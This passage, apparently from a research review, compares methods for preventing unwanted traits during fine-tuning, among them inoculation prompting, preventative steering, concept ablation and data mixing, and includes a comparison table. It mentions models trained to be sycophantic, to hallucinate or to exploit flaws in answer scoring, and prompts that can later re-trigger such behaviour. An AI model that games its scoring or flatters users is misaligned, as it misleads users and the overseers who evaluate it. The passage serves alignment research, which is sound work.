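Preventative steering may leave weaker triggers than inoculation prompting. In experiments on sycophancy in Gemma 2B and on false trivia answers in Qwen3-32B, restoring the inoculation prompt brought back less of the unwanted behaviour in steered models than in inoculated ones. In a Mistral model trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, the two methods were about equal. But the steered models had never trained with that prompt, so the test favours steering. Adding the steering vector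 back would be a fairer test, but on the trivia data the vector produced little misalignment even in untreated models. The emergent misalignment results are also weak evidence, because the untreated models gave misaligned answers only 2.6% and 1.4% of the time, on eight questions.

Steering also has side effects. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained models to hallucinate (make up facts) or to be sycophantic while adding the matching vector. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering against hallucination cut the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 72.3% to 4.4%, although the model still hallucinated heavily. On a Llama model, steering against sycophancy raised the rate on the same benchmark from 8.2% to 11.9%. General knowledge and coherence barely changed, so the usual capability tests would have missed both effects. The study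 used single runs and did not test ablation, but a developer using CAFT should test refusals too, because the directions it deletes may also overlap with those involved in refusal.

### Which method to choose

| Method | Must the bad behaviour be known? | Needs a direction? | If the narrow task uses the concept | Changes to the data | Access and computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Yes | No, a classifier is enough | Removes task examples too | Deletes examples or tokens | Data only; one scoring pass |
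| Ordinary data mixed in | Only roughly | No | Keeps the narrow behaviour best | Adds about 5% | Fine-tuning service is enough; selection needs aligned and misaligned models |
| Inoculation prompting | Yes, and the model must show it on request | No | Works, but may weaken the skill | Edits prompts | Fine-tuning service is enough; almost no extra cost |
| Preventative steering | Yes | Yes | Works, but may remove the narrow behaviour | None | Activations; under one GPU-hour to find the vector in Kaczér and colleagues' tests |
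| Inoculation adapter | Yes | No, but needs examples of the trait | Works, with some loss of the wanted trait | None to the task data | Weights; one extra training run |
| Reward shaping | Yes | A direction or a classifier | Penalises the concept in the task too | None | Training loss; a score for each answer |
| KL penalty | No | No | Resists all large changes | None, or neutral text | Original model's predictions |
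| CAFT | Usually; PCA can reveal it | Yes | May lose the task or rebuild the concept | None | Activations; often an earlier training run to find directions |

Ablation makes most sense when the model should not use the concept at all. In the biographies, gender is a cue that differs between examples, and adding a fixed vector doesn't remove that difference. If the activations have a gender component of 1 for women and −1 for men, adding 5 gives 6 and 4, which a classifier can still tell apart. Projecting out the component gives zero for both. Preventative steering is a poor fit here because it is designed for traits that the training answers share. If the developer has a clear output score, the reliance penalty may work even better than ablation.

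Ablation also doesn't involve training the model with a prompt that tells it to be malicious, so there is no such prompt that could later trigger malicious behavior. This matters where users can write their own system prompts. But ablation and steering both interfere with the model's internal representations during training. A developer who plans to audit the finished model using those representations has a reason to prefer changing prompts or data, because the audit is then more independent of the training method.

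Steering is better than ablation when the model needs the concept to fit the training answers but should not keep it afterwards, because supplying the concept temporarily reduces the training pressure to rebuild it. An inoculation prompt does the same with less access to the model, provided that the model follows it. An adapter is worth the extra training run if the model refuses the prompt or cannot yet show the trait.

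A developer may want the model to use a concept in the narrow task but not elsewhere, for example to write convincing villains but treat its users well. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data is then more promising than steering, because the model can learn from them where the behaviour doesn't belong. Steering could remove the villains too, as it removed most of the bad medical advice in the larger Qwen model. Ordinary conversations are also a good starting point if the developer doesn't know what might go wrong. In that case, a KL penalty is worth adding only if the task doesn't require the model to reverse its existing behaviour.
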